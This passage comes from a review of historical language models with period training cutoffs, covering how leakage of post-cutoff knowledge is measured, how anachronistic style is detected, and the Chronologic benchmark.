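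Levine and colleagues earlier plotted such a curve for talkie-1930 using the *New York Times* events, and it rises most steeply only in the 1950s and 1960s. Even a model without leaked text need not show a jump in 1931, since many of the people and institutions in the news that year were already familiar. But leaked text could also have delayed the rise, because talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The curve isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. There is also no modern model's curve to compare it with, so it's unclear whether some decades are simply harder to describe.

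Luo and colleagues' test set, HISTORY-EVENT, contains 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines of each century. For the vintage models, surprisal starts to rise shortly before the cutoff and stays higher afterwards. For comparison, they also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta. Its surprisal is roughly flat over the three centuries and falls slightly towards the present, so the later events are no harder to predict for a model trained on text about them.

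The base version of talkie averages 1.14 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.61 on events after it, a ratio of 1.41. The ratio is 1.30 for the base version of TypewriterLM and 1.19 for TimeCapsuleLLM, the model of London publications up to 1875. These ratios shouldn't be used to rank how clean the models are, because TimeCapsuleLLM already assigns very low probability to events before its cutoff, at 1.65 bits per byte, which leaves less room for a rise. Llama also has a ratio of 1.42 at its own 2023 cutoff, but only 38 of the events come after it.

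The descriptions are in present-day English, which complicates the results for the vintage models. A sentence about a moon landing combines words that rarely appear together in the training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff, so the sentence's surprisal would be high even if the model had learned of the landing. Decade averages are also insensitive to rare leaks, because if a model has learned of one event in a hundred from the 1930s, the average for that decade barely changes.

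### Asking about the events directly

To look for rare leaks, Luo and colleagues asked each model whether it knew of an event, what the event was and when it happened. They dropped events whose descriptions included a year and kept 1,744 that a modern Google model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, could explain and date correctly. Gemini also graded the answers. Under the *strict* standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information not in the question. The *relaxed* standard required only the extra information.

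The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The LIMA version of TypewriterLM was trained to chat on 1,030 examples, and the self-instruct version on 287,860. Mr. Chatterbox is a small hobby model of Victorian English.

| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
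| talkie-1930, chat | 1930 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, self-instruct | 1913 | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TypewriterLM, LIMA | 1913 | 3.6 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900, chat | 1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Leakage is below 1% for every model, but the two right-hand columns are misleading by themselves because they make weak models look uncontaminated. TimeCapsuleLLM has a perfect score because it can answer almost nothing. A model that gives no useful answer about 1805 will give none about 1936 either, even if its training text contained a lot of later material.

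Correct guesses can also make strong models look worse than they are. Fittschen and colleagues tested models on word senses by taking sentences from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and leaving out a word near the end. They counted an answer as correct if the missing word was among the model's 100 most probable completions. The dictionary gives the year in which each sense first appears, so a correct answer for a sense newer than the model's period could be a leak. But a good model can sometimes work out the answer from the rest of the sentence. If the sentence mentions gold, "silver" is a reasonable guess even for a model whose training data never mentions silver medals.

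Their solution was to divide by the model's success on material it should know:

leakage = correct answers on items from after the cutoff / all items from after the cutoff

recall = correct answers on items from up to the cutoff / all items from up to the cutoff

recall-normalised leakage = leakage / recall

A value of 0 means the test found no leak, and a value near 1 means the cutoff makes no difference to the model's performance. By this measure, modern models fine-tuned on old books leaked more than models trained from scratch on the same books.

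The same calculation works for HISTORY-EVENT, although Luo and colleagues do not report it. Under the relaxed standard, the chat version of talkie scores 0.9% after its cutoff and 53.3% before it, so its recall-normalised leakage is 0.9 / 53.3, or 0.017. For the self-instruct version of TypewriterLM it is 0.6 / 20.3, or 0.030. Talkie therefore has lower normalised leakage than TypewriterLM, despite its higher raw rate.

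That reversal is weak evidence that talkie is cleaner. Its 0.9% comes from about nine of 1,025 questions, and TypewriterLM's 0.6% from about seven of 1,168, so a few answers either way would change the order. The ratio also varies across the three versions of TypewriterLM (about 0.07 for the base model, 0.03 for self-instruct and 0.015 for LIMA), although they share the same initial training. Chat training increased the denominator by making the model much better at answering questions about the past, but it probably did not remove what the model had learned from later documents. Mr. Chatterbox's ratio is also about 0.07, but it is based on only one correct answer after its cutoff and six before.

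The measure also assumes that a clean model would score zero on later events. Under the relaxed standard it might not, because a plausible guess at the outcome of a war or the purpose of an organisation may count as knowledge. The strict standard is safer because it requires the year, but it can miss leaks. Talkie's strict score after its cutoff is 0.0%, yet in a previous run it correctly dated the start of the New Deal to 1933. The only strict success after 1913 comes from the self-instruct version of TypewriterLM. In an example that Luo and colleagues print, this version correctly dates the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919.

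### What a curve tracks: the case of Lüshi-1840

Liu ran the most careful test so far of what a surprisal curve measures. Lüshi-1840, the model of classical Chinese, should contain no information about events after 1840. Liu tested it mainly on the annals in *Qingshi gao*, a draft history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals cover 1645 to 1911 in order, so the test includes events on both sides of the cutoff in the same kind of prose. The training text did not include *Qingshi gao*.

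Liu divided the model's surprisal per character by that of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same paragraphs. This removes much of the variation that comes from some years simply being harder to write about. The main result compares events after 1840 with events up to 1820:

post/pre ratio = (relative surprisal after 1840) / (relative surprisal up to 1820) = 1.326 / 0.958 = 1.38

The 95% interval is 1.33 to 1.44. The ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01 for four general-purpose modern models. A single compiler drafted the chapters for 1736 to 1874, and the ratio for Lüshi-1840 in those chapters alone was 1.40, so a change of author does not explain the rise.

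However, relative surprisal starts rising well before 1840. It climbs from a low of 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 by the 1820s, 1.20 by the 1840s and finally 1.45. The rise is gradual because historical sources appear later than the events they describe. Much of the model's training text about the Qing came from official court chronicles, each covering one emperor's reign. The chronicle for the reign from 1821 to 1850 was not complete until 1856, too late to be included, and other books written before 1840 covered the 1820s and 1830s only thinly. Liu confirmed this by measuring the share of six-character sequences in the test paragraphs that also occur in the training text. It falls from 17% for events up to 1820 to 13% for the 1820s, 10% for the 1830s and 2–4% after the 1840s.

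Liu then trained three smaller models, of 294 million parameters each, to see whether changing the sources would change the curve. One used text up to 1644 and another used text up to 1840. The third, the extended model, used the same text as the 1840 model plus the later court records and some other late books. These additions made up only 2.7% of the total. The post/pre ratio was 1.33 for the 1840 model and 1.16 for the extended one. The two models' surprisal differed by at most 2% in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, when the added records begin.

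Liu accidentally left the records for 1821 to 1861 out of an earlier version of the extended model, which provided a further check. That version's surprisal was 5 to 10% higher than the final version's from the 1820s to the 1850s and almost the same in every other decade. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that the curve depends on the sources about each decade in a model's training data. The extended model's ratio is still above 1, and Liu does not explain the remaining excess. Thinner coverage of the late Qing or Qwen's better knowledge of the period could be responsible.

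The talkie and TypewriterLM curves probably follow the same rule. A book published in 1913 describes 1900 more fully than it does 1912, which may be why TypewriterLM's surprisal begins to rise before its cutoff. A bend in such a curve shows roughly when coverage thins out, not the date of the last document.

It also reveals little about small amounts of late text. When Liu audited the books, at least four looked later than 1840, and others carried modern notes or prefaces, but none of the tests on the finished model detected this material. An earlier version of the model had much heavier contamination, and only a very specific prompt exposed it. When given the names of the Qing reigns in order up to the one current in 1840, that version ranked the first character of the following reign's name as the most probable next character, although nobody in 1840 could have known that name. The final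 model ranked the same character 203rd.

### Adapted models and opinions without dates

The HISTORY-EVENT results include no adapted models, and no one seems to have run this test on MonadGPT or on Underwood and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. There are a few partial substitutes, including Fittschen and colleagues' comparison on word senses.

Liu tested one adapted model, SikuGPT2-v1, whose makers further trained a model of modern Chinese on an imperial library completed in 1782. On an unpunctuated version of the Qing annals, its post/pre ratio was 1.20, compared with 1.39 for Lüshi-1840, and its surprisal also began to rise in the 1820s. The model had no cutoff, even though its curve looks like evidence of one. Its original training may have included very little about late Qing court politics, or the further training may have weakened what it had learned about them. In either case, an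 adapted model can show a convincing rise in surprisal on one subject while keeping modern knowledge of others.

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change the year that a modern model treats as the present. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 on chat examples with all the years shifted by a fixed amount. When the target was 1988, the model said the year was 1988, but its verb tenses still implied 2020. The tenses matched the target in only one of eight such models. Prompting did no better. After chat training that included a statement of the current year, a model gave the year in its instructions as the current one for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its tenses matched for only 1.7%. These experiments used altered dates and no period text, so continued pretraining on millions of old pages might work better. But the results show that an adapted model's answer about the date is poor evidence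 of what it has kept from its original training.

Some finance researchers also adapt existing models instead of training a new one each year. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) describes a method that trains a small set of additional parameters on text from before each decision date and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the original model was trained on text from after that date, that text can still influence the adapted model, even if the additional text is dated correctly.

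All of these tests concern facts, word meanings or the implied date, and extending them to attitudes takes more than writing new questions. Measuring recall-normalised leakage requires items that a clean model could not know. For events, these items can be chosen by date, so "the United Nations" works for a model of 1913. But a clean 1913 model could already know the view that wives should have equal legal rights, because Mill had argued for it in print by 1869.

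A rise in surprisal at the cutoff is still weak, indirect evidence about attitudes. It suggests that most of the model's training text about the world dates from before then, and a vintage model's outlook probably came from the same text. This inference applies only to the initial training. Talkie's chat training used a Claude model to judge its answers, and such a judge could shift talkie's opinions without teaching it about any events after 1930, so talkie's score on HISTORY-EVENT would not change.

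## Detecting anachronism in what a model writes

A model's prose can reflect a different period from its knowledge. Talkie-1930 has almost no knowledge of the world after 1930, yet an early version wrote in the style of web listicles. A modern model with knowledge of the United Nations' whole history may write a page about 1850 without mentioning it. Researchers therefore need ways to judge a model's writing as well as its knowledge.

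Wrong dates are easy to detect. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 sorted possible from impossible events involving US presidents, in batches of up to 20, with over 90% accuracy. A turn of phrase or a moral assumption is harder to check because it has no fixed dates, unlike a president's time in office.

### Scoring single words

The simplest tests of style look at one word at a time. Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, in *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?* (2024), tested masked models, which guess a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They prepared 60 sentences with a gap, of which 20 were typical of Early Modern English, 20 were typical of the present and 20 could belong to either. They then rated each word that a model proposed, from −1 for Early Modern to 1 for modern, and weighted the ratings by the model's probabilities:

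bias = Σ p(w) × rating(w)

In "Why wilt ___ be offended by that?", the modern model BERT Base gives "thou" a probability of 0.712. MacBERTh, a model trained from scratch on texts from 1500 to 1950, gives it 0.987. The models differ much more on "Have you come ___ to torment us before the time?", which the team rated as neutral. BERT Base gives "here" a probability of 0.924, while MacBERTh gives "hither" 0.740, for a bias of −0.76. The old verb form "wilt" is enough to draw "thou" out of a modern model, but a sentence without such a cue exposes the model's default. (The neutral sentence adapts a verse of the King James Bible that has "hither" in the same place, so MacBERTh's answer may partly reflect memorisation.)

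The team extended the method to seven Latin models in *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time, Masked Models Disregard That* (2025), this time basing the ratings on word frequencies. "Senatus", for example, is common in Latin of the first century BC and rare in Latin written since the fifteenth century, and the reverse is true of "christo". Each model filled gaps in 5,000 sentences from each period. Most scores were close to neutral, and the models differed little. Cuscito and colleagues suspect this is because the models' training text mixes all periods of Latin. But a model trained on Latin Wikipedia, which is modern writing, did fairly well on the classical sentences, so the test may also not be sensitive enough to separate the models.

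Word lists of this kind measure vocabulary and, to some extent, subject matter. The 2024 paper suggests adding items about customs and attitudes to social groups, but the Latin study did not include any.

### Estimating the date of a passage

A passage gives more evidence of anachronism than a single word does. In a 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate publication dates. They then had other models continue passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, and compared the estimated dates of these continuations with the estimated dates of real passages from the period.

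One of the passages discusses early colour film and then turns to "cold light" in photography. GPT-4o continued the passage by writing that cold light had "revolutionized the approach to capturing images", and then mentioned wildlife and "candid human photography". GPT-1914, the small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote about gelatine plates and paper coated with collodion.

To compare two sets of estimated dates, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose someone picks a passage at random, with equal odds, from either the real set or the model's set, and reveals only its estimated date. The divergence is the average amount of information that this date gives about which set the passage came from. Measured in bits, it is 0 if the dates in both sets have the same distribution and 1 if the two sets never overlap. A value of 0.31 is worth as much as a clue that settles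 the question for 31% of passages and is useless for the rest. (The paper does not give its unit. With natural logarithms, the maximum would be about 0.69.)

The divergence between GPT-4o's continuations and real prose was 0.310 when the prompt contained one period passage and 0.350 when it contained twenty. The estimated dates of its prose peaked in the twenty-first century, and the extra examples did not shift them earlier. The divergence was only 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations.

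The classifier may miss subtle traces of modern style because it learned to distinguish the prose of 1910 from the prose of 1990, not real prose from a good imitation. Underwood and colleagues warn that it probably relies on coarse features of style. By this test alone, fine-tuning would appear to have removed all traces of modern style for a small fraction of the cost of a vintage model.

Short passages also contain limited evidence of their date. In *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Raihan and Zampieri (2026) had commercial models assign British texts to one of three 70-year periods between 1710 and 1920. With five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.48 on 10-token extracts and 0.85 on 50-token extracts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell 1855 from 1915, since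 both fall in the last period. Some correct answers may also come from memory. The sample prompt for this test contains the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, which a model can date without considering the style.

Even so, this result contrasts with the 2025 experiment. GPT-4o could usually recognise a passage's broad period but could not write in that period's style when asked.

### What expert readers catch

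For their human tests, Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages from 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand differently. Besides the encyclopedia entry on beri-beri, they included one on Alsace, which was then part of Germany, and a 1913 description of sunrise on the moon, whose author imagined rich colours because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The team wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the questions and answers. They trained five versions, each on four-fifths of the material, so that they could put every question to a version that had not been trained on its answer. They also put the same questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning.

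Three experts then read 120 answers each and decided whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have written them. They agreed 79.4% of the time, but agreement by chance was also likely because "plausible" was twice as common as "not plausible". Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the agreement beyond chance the raters achieved. The reported figures imply a chance rate of about 53.8%:

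kappa = (0.794 − 0.538) / (1 − 0.538) = 0.554

This is usually considered moderate agreement. The experts found the task hard and often had to look up what people knew in 1914.

For the second test, new experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from the models and one from the period source, and had to pick the real one. The table gives the results of both tests.

| Source of the answer | Judged plausible for 1914 | Picked as the real passage |
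|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80.0% | 30% |
| Real prose, 1905–1914 | Not tested | 56% |

The plausibility scores are hard to interpret because the experts did not rate any real passages. If they would have accepted only 80% of genuine prose, the fine-tuned model's score would match that of real writing. The experts also did not penalise disclaimers such as "I am not familiar with *x* as of 1914", which probably inflated the scores. Depending on the model, these disclaimers appeared in up to 20% of answers.

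A later experiment gives a rough idea of how often experts reject genuine text. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed two English scholars ten real Victorian passages and ten generated by TimeCapsuleLLM, and asked which were real. The scholars mistook real passages for generated ones in 9 of 20 judgments (45%). One dismissed a passage by Anthony Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected one by Charles Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s, although it was in use in the nineteenth century. He also accepted a generated passage about parish life, despite its stray asterisks, because it was "boring as hell". Agreement between the two scholars was low (kappa = 0.271).

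Grigorian and Yaghoobian conclude that language models have disrupted the cues scholars use to recognise authentic prose. Two readers are too few to support this conclusion, and there is no comparison with scholars from before such models existed. Being asked to look for machine-written passages may also have made both readers more suspicious. Their error rate doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which addressed a different question, but it is a good reason not to treat expert judgments of single passages as fact.

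The intruder test avoids much of this difficulty because readers compare answers to the same question. Readers chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, above the 25% that random guessing would give each source, but only because they rarely chose the two unadapted models. When they picked either the real passage or the fine-tuned model's answer, they picked the real one 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

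The date classifier found almost no difference between fine-tuned and real prose, but expert readers found a clear one. Part of this gap may come from differences between the two tests. The readers saw a different fine-tuned model, trained on about 200 question-and-answer pairs instead of 2,000 continuations, and the team had chosen difficult subjects for it. But the classifier could not have detected a modern explanation of beri-beri written in good Edwardian prose, no matter how the team had trained the model.

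Some of what the readers detected may also have been tidiness rather than anachronism, since machine-written prose can be too tidy for any period. One scholar in the *TimeCapsule* experiment correctly identified all ten generated passages, which he often found "a touch more concrete and clear" than real Victorian prose. That model had learned only from texts of 1800 to 1875, so modern influence is an unlikely explanation. An intruder test is therefore hard for a historical model to pass, and failing it does not prove leakage.

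### How Chronologic poses its questions

*Chronologic*, released in September 2026, bases its scoring mainly on comparison with real texts. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, newspapers, trial records, textbooks and novels. They started with a random selection of books, removed well-known authors, and then looked for missing perspectives, adding works by women, a memoir by a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo.

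Models might have memorised some of these texts. To check, the team gave four models 60 extracts, each with an obscure or invented name removed. The models filled in none of the names correctly in 240 attempts.

The questions fall into three groups:

- **Filling gaps (359 questions).** The model supplies a missing phrase or sentence, or the opening sentence of a paragraph.
- **Generation (273 questions).** The model writes a passage for a given setting, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. One question asks what a theosophical magazine of 1903 would have said about the fate of the soul after death.
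- **Knowledge and inference (234 questions).** These include facts from period reference books and problems from textbooks, such as the force needed to move part of a lathe in 1895.

Each question comes with a context frame. For a factual question, the frame may give only a date and a country. For a question of opinion, it describes the kind of publication and often the author. One question about Macaulay, for example, specifies an Indian nationalist historian of 1922. To test whether the frames matter, the team shuffled them so that GPT-5.4 received questions with the wrong frames. Its score fell by about 6 points on filling gaps, 7 on knowledge and 14 on generation. The model was therefore using the frames, most of all where a good answer depends on who is speaking.

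The third group includes 62 abstention questions, which nobody could have answered at the time. One asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the standpoint of a 1924 radio handbook. The correct reply is "insufficient information", because the antenna did not exist until the 1940s. The prompt explicitly allows this reply.

A modern model can use its later knowledge to pass this kind of question, by recalling when the antenna was invented and leaving that knowledge out of its answer. A vintage model that has never seen the term may guess its meaning and fail. Passing therefore shows that a model keeps later facts out of its answers, but not that it lacks them.

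### Comparing the probabilities of set answers

Likelihood scoring, one of the benchmark's two scoring methods, doesn't require the model to write anything. The team computes the average surprisal per token of the real answer and of several *distractors*, which are wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The answer with the lowest average counts as the model's choice. This method requires access to the model's token probabilities, so the team used it only on models whose parameters are public.

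The base version of talkie-1930 did best, choosing the real answer for 39.5% of the gap-filling questions, 24.9% of the questions that ask for a passage in a given setting, and 44.0% of the knowledge and inference questions. Its modern twin scored 18.2%, 13.6% and 34.1%. Qwen2.5-72B, a modern model more than five times as large, scored 10.8%, 8.8% and 38.0%.

Modern models can do worse than random guessing on the longer answers because style largely determines the probability of a long passage. These models can assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English than to a right one in the English of 1880. Likelihood scoring can thus reveal a leak of style that might not show in a model's writing. The comparison between talkie and its twin is the most useful because the two models differ mainly in their training text. Talkie's lead is about twice as large on filling gaps as on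 knowledge.

Modern models also wrote many of the distractors, and models with similar training could be especially likely to choose them. Part of talkie's lead may therefore come from being less likely to choose machine-written English in general. Underwood and colleagues raise the possibility of a bias toward the distractors only for the models that wrote them.

Probabilities would also be the better tool for studying attitudes. The team imagines taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes when the advice is framed as coming from another decade, country or kind of writing. This could show, for instance, whether fiction already treated some officially disreputable behaviour as normal. But the experiment needs a model with trustworthy probabilities, and the team concludes that none of the models it tested is good enough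 yet.

### Judging answers that a model writes itself

In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and the team scores style and substance separately. A new date classifier, trained on 66,000 passages from 1700 onwards, provides the first part of the style score. If the classifier assigns a date of 1907 to an answer meant for 1880, the gap may be due more to the classifier than to the answer. The team therefore compares the size and direction of the error with the classifier's errors on genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of 1880, and records the answer's rank among them as a percentile.

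If a model's prose matched the period perfectly, its percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 1. The *date fidelity* score measures how far they depart from that:

date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

W is the distance between the model's percentiles and an even spread. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 if every answer looks more modern, or every answer more archaic, than all the genuine passages. W₀ is the small distance that occurs by chance in a sample of genuine prose of the same size. With W at 0.10 and W₀ at 0.02, the score would be 83.

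This is a stricter test than the 2025 study's because the target date changes from question to question. A model that always wrote in the style of 1880 would look too old-fashioned for some questions and too modern for others.

A second classifier estimates whether a human or a machine wrote a passage, regardless of its date. The team advises against giving this *human authenticity* score much weight because fine-tuning can easily raise it, but the score helps distinguish modern prose from prose that sounds like a language model.

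Claude Sonnet 4.6 judges substance on the 520 questions that have clearly right or wrong answers. It compares the model's answer with a real one, both unlabeled, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. When the team tested the judge on answers of known quality, it accepted a wrong answer 2.7% of the time and rejected a valid one 4.2% of the time.

The other 346 questions, including all the generation questions, have no such sharp boundary. Would a Quaker magazine in the United States really have written this about the treatment of Indians in the 1860s? Here the team borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners rank essays by comparing them in pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 compares each real answer and distractor with every other and decides which fits the context better. A Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system for chess players, then gives each answer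 a strength θ so that

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a))

These strengths stay fixed. The judge compares a new answer with every reference answer twice, once in each order, and the new answer's wins and losses determine its strength. Editors also guide the judge by listing reasons to reject each distractor.

For example, a question based on J. G. Barnard's 1861 discussion of coastal guns asks what use the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns have and whether rifled guns will replace all smooth-bores. The table shows the ranked reference answers and GPT-4o's answer.

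| Answer | Strength θ | Editors' comment |
|---|---|---|
| Barnard, first passage | 4.33 | Real answer |
| Barnard, second passage | 1.40 | Real answer |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 | Very close, but suspiciously condensed |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 | Too sure that rifled guns will win |
| Real text of 1873 | −2.33 | British terms, and written too late |
| GPT-4o | −1.65 | None (the answer under test) |
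| Real text of 1864 | −3.12 | About siege warfare, not coastal defence |

GPT-4o wrote that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat the texts of 1864 and 1873 in both orders but lost twice to each machine-written distractor. The formula gives it about a 4.5% chance of beating even the weaker of Barnard's passages.

The judge did not record its reasons, but Underwood and colleagues think GPT-4o's answer probably lost because of a warning in the editors' list against an answer that "knows too much about the future". The editors wrote that comment about Gemini's answer, but GPT-4o's phrase has the same fault. An engineer in 1861 might have expected rifled guns to improve, but "until" implies that their triumph was certain. Every word in the sentence fits the period, so a date classifier would probably have missed the problem.

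The two genuine nineteenth-century texts also did badly. One was only twelve years too late and came from the wrong country. Period prose can be free of modern influence and still be wrong for the writer a question describes.

A final step converts strengths into scores from 0 to 100. The team set the average real answer at 90, partly because real answers to the same question differ in strength, as Barnard's two passages do. GPT-4o's answer scores 15.9.

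### Why the two rankings disagree

The next table shows the free-generation results for models not adapted to the period. The second-to-last column gives the average error in years, where a positive number means the prose is too modern.

| Model | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
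| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

Talkie no longer leads in free generation, partly because the strongest competitors were left out of likelihood scoring, as their developers do not release the models. The tasks also require different abilities. Likelihood scoring measures only whether a model gives period answers a high probability, whereas free generation requires it to follow complicated instructions, and talkie's chat version has trouble even with filling a gap. A large reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering,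 needs to find only one suitable answer in free generation.

Talkie's prose also matches a specific period less precisely than that of the best commercial models. Its training data probably includes more text from the years closer to 1930, which would shift its style towards that date. Training only on text from before a cutoff does not teach a model to distinguish the decades before it, as Benjamin Breen's experiments in Res Obscura with undated questions had already suggested.

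The best generation score, 71.7, is about 18 points below the score of an average real answer. Underwood and colleagues consider this a visible gap and describe the model's answers as pastiche. OpenAI's models have improved quickly, though, from 26.0 in summer 2024 to 44.0 in spring 2025 and 71.7 in summer 2026, probably without any deliberate effort to make them better at this task.

Imitating a period is harder for these models than recognising a bad imitation. In one test, each model was shown its own answers that had scored below half marks, each paired with a real answer. Reasoning models rejected their own answer 71 to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

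In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 also explained its choices. It was given four sentences about sleeves, two of them from an American women's magazine of 1871, and correctly identified the two that were from elsewhere. It said it rejected one, which was machine-written, because a fashion writer would have named a fabric or a type of sleeve. It placed the other in Britain around 1825 to 1835, citing terms such as "pelisse" and "gros de Naples". These explanations may not describe how the model reached its choices, but a person could check them against period magazines.

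Talkie's human authenticity score is 32.1, hardly better than GPT-5.6's, although it was trained on almost no text from after 1930. So not all of the pastiche seems to come from modern text. Both models have a recognisable machine style. A model can recognise its own answers by that style as well as by anachronisms, so the success rates of 71 to 84% overstate how well models detect anachronisms.

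A model can score well in free generation even if its underlying probabilities do not resemble those of the period. Researchers therefore cannot rely on GPT-6-Astra to measure how likely a view was in 1870.

### How far to trust the scores

Language models judge the substance of every answer, and their modern training may bias their judgments. The team limited this risk by giving the judge a real answer for comparison and written reasons for rejection, then checked the rankings against human judgments. Six readers compared 90 pairs of answers, with two readers per pair. The readers agreed with one another 66.7% of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9% of the time. The team had deliberately included many close pairs, so low agreement was to be expected.

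This shows that the judge is about as reliable as another reader, but the readers are modern too. If living scholars and Claude shared a false idea of how a clergyman of 1850 talked, their agreement would not reveal it. Both judges are also Claude models, so the team did not score any of Anthropic's models because of the conflict of interest, and says that scoring them would require a different judge.

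Small gaps between models mean little. A difference of 10 generation points corresponds to a 55% chance that a reader will prefer the higher-scoring model's answer, and gaps smaller than about 11 points are not statistically significant. GPT-5.6's lead over GPT-5.4 and talkie's lead over GPT-4o could therefore both be noise.

The sources also limit the results. They are all in English, and about two-thirds of the questions come from the last 50 years of the century covered. Even with the deliberate search for neglected voices, published writing mostly records elite experience, so Poibeau's objection in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* applies to the test as much as to the models.

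None of the columns measures attitudes. Underwood and colleagues chose not to separate culture from the rest of language, because they think tests of culture tend to reward stereotypes. Their generation questions touch on religion, manners and empire, but an answer can lose points for a modern moral view, a factual slip or an implausible tone, and the score does not distinguish between them. A model could raise its score from 71.7 to 80 by fixing its vocabulary while its moral judgments stayed as modern as before.

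## How much of the modern model survives further training on old text

A few hundred examples can make a modern model's prose look authentic to an automatic dating model, but later meanings of words are much harder to remove. After further training on ten million tokens from 1750–1820, one model still favoured a word sense first recorded in 1970. These experiments tested language and knowledge rather than attitudes.

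### New and adapted models on the same books

Fittschen and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the same books to train new models and to adapt a modern one. They took the books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and sorted them into five periods: 1750–1820, 1820–1850, 1850–1880, 1880–1910 and 1910–1940. Each period supplied 10 million tokens for training and 5 million for testing. A language model estimated each book's date from its title and author. In a hand-checked sample, excluding errors of more than 50 years, 88% of the estimates were within ten years of the true date. Some books are probably in the wrong period, so even the new models may have learned from a small amount of later text.

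For each period, the team trained a 345-million-parameter model from scratch, using a method designed for small collections of text. Two "teacher" models first learn from the books, and a third model then learns from both the books and the teachers' probabilities.

They also adapted Llama-3-8B, a modern Meta model with 8 billion parameters. They used DoRA, a method that keeps nearly all the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. At this scale, adaptation was slower, taking about eight hours per period on one A100 processor, compared with about four and a half hours to train a model from scratch.

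The team first measured surprisal on unseen books from all five periods. Each new model had its lowest surprisal on books from its own period, and surprisal rose steadily for older and newer books. The adapted models had low surprisal on books from every period. Those adapted to the earlier periods still had clearly lower surprisal on books from their own period, but those adapted to the later ones showed hardly any difference. Llama could probably already predict late nineteenth-century prose well, so the extra training had less to change. The training runs fit this explanation, since the models for periods after 1850 stopped improving after one pass through the books, while those for earlier periods kept improving during a second.

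Low surprisal on text from every period doesn't prove leakage, since a model could predict many kinds of prose and still keep them separate. A grammar test was more revealing. It uses pairs such as "Only Nina ever falls asleep" and "Even Nina ever falls asleep", of which speakers of present-day English accept only the first, and counts how often a model gives the first sentence a higher probability.

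The new model for 1820–1850 never preferred the modern pattern. Later new models preferred it in 33% of pairs for 1850–1880, 82% for 1880–1910 and 91% for 1910–1940. The adapted models preferred it in 92% to 100% of pairs, whatever their period. Llama preferred it in 90% of pairs before adaptation, so further training on ten million tokens from 1750–1820 did not move it towards the older pattern.

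Poor training alone doesn't explain the new models' low scores, because random guessing would score about 50%. The scores may not reflect a change in English as a whole, however. Fittschen and colleagues warn that the trend could be specific to their books, and "even" with "ever" is about as common in the earliest books as in the latest. Either way, the new models learned a pattern from the books that the adapted models missed.

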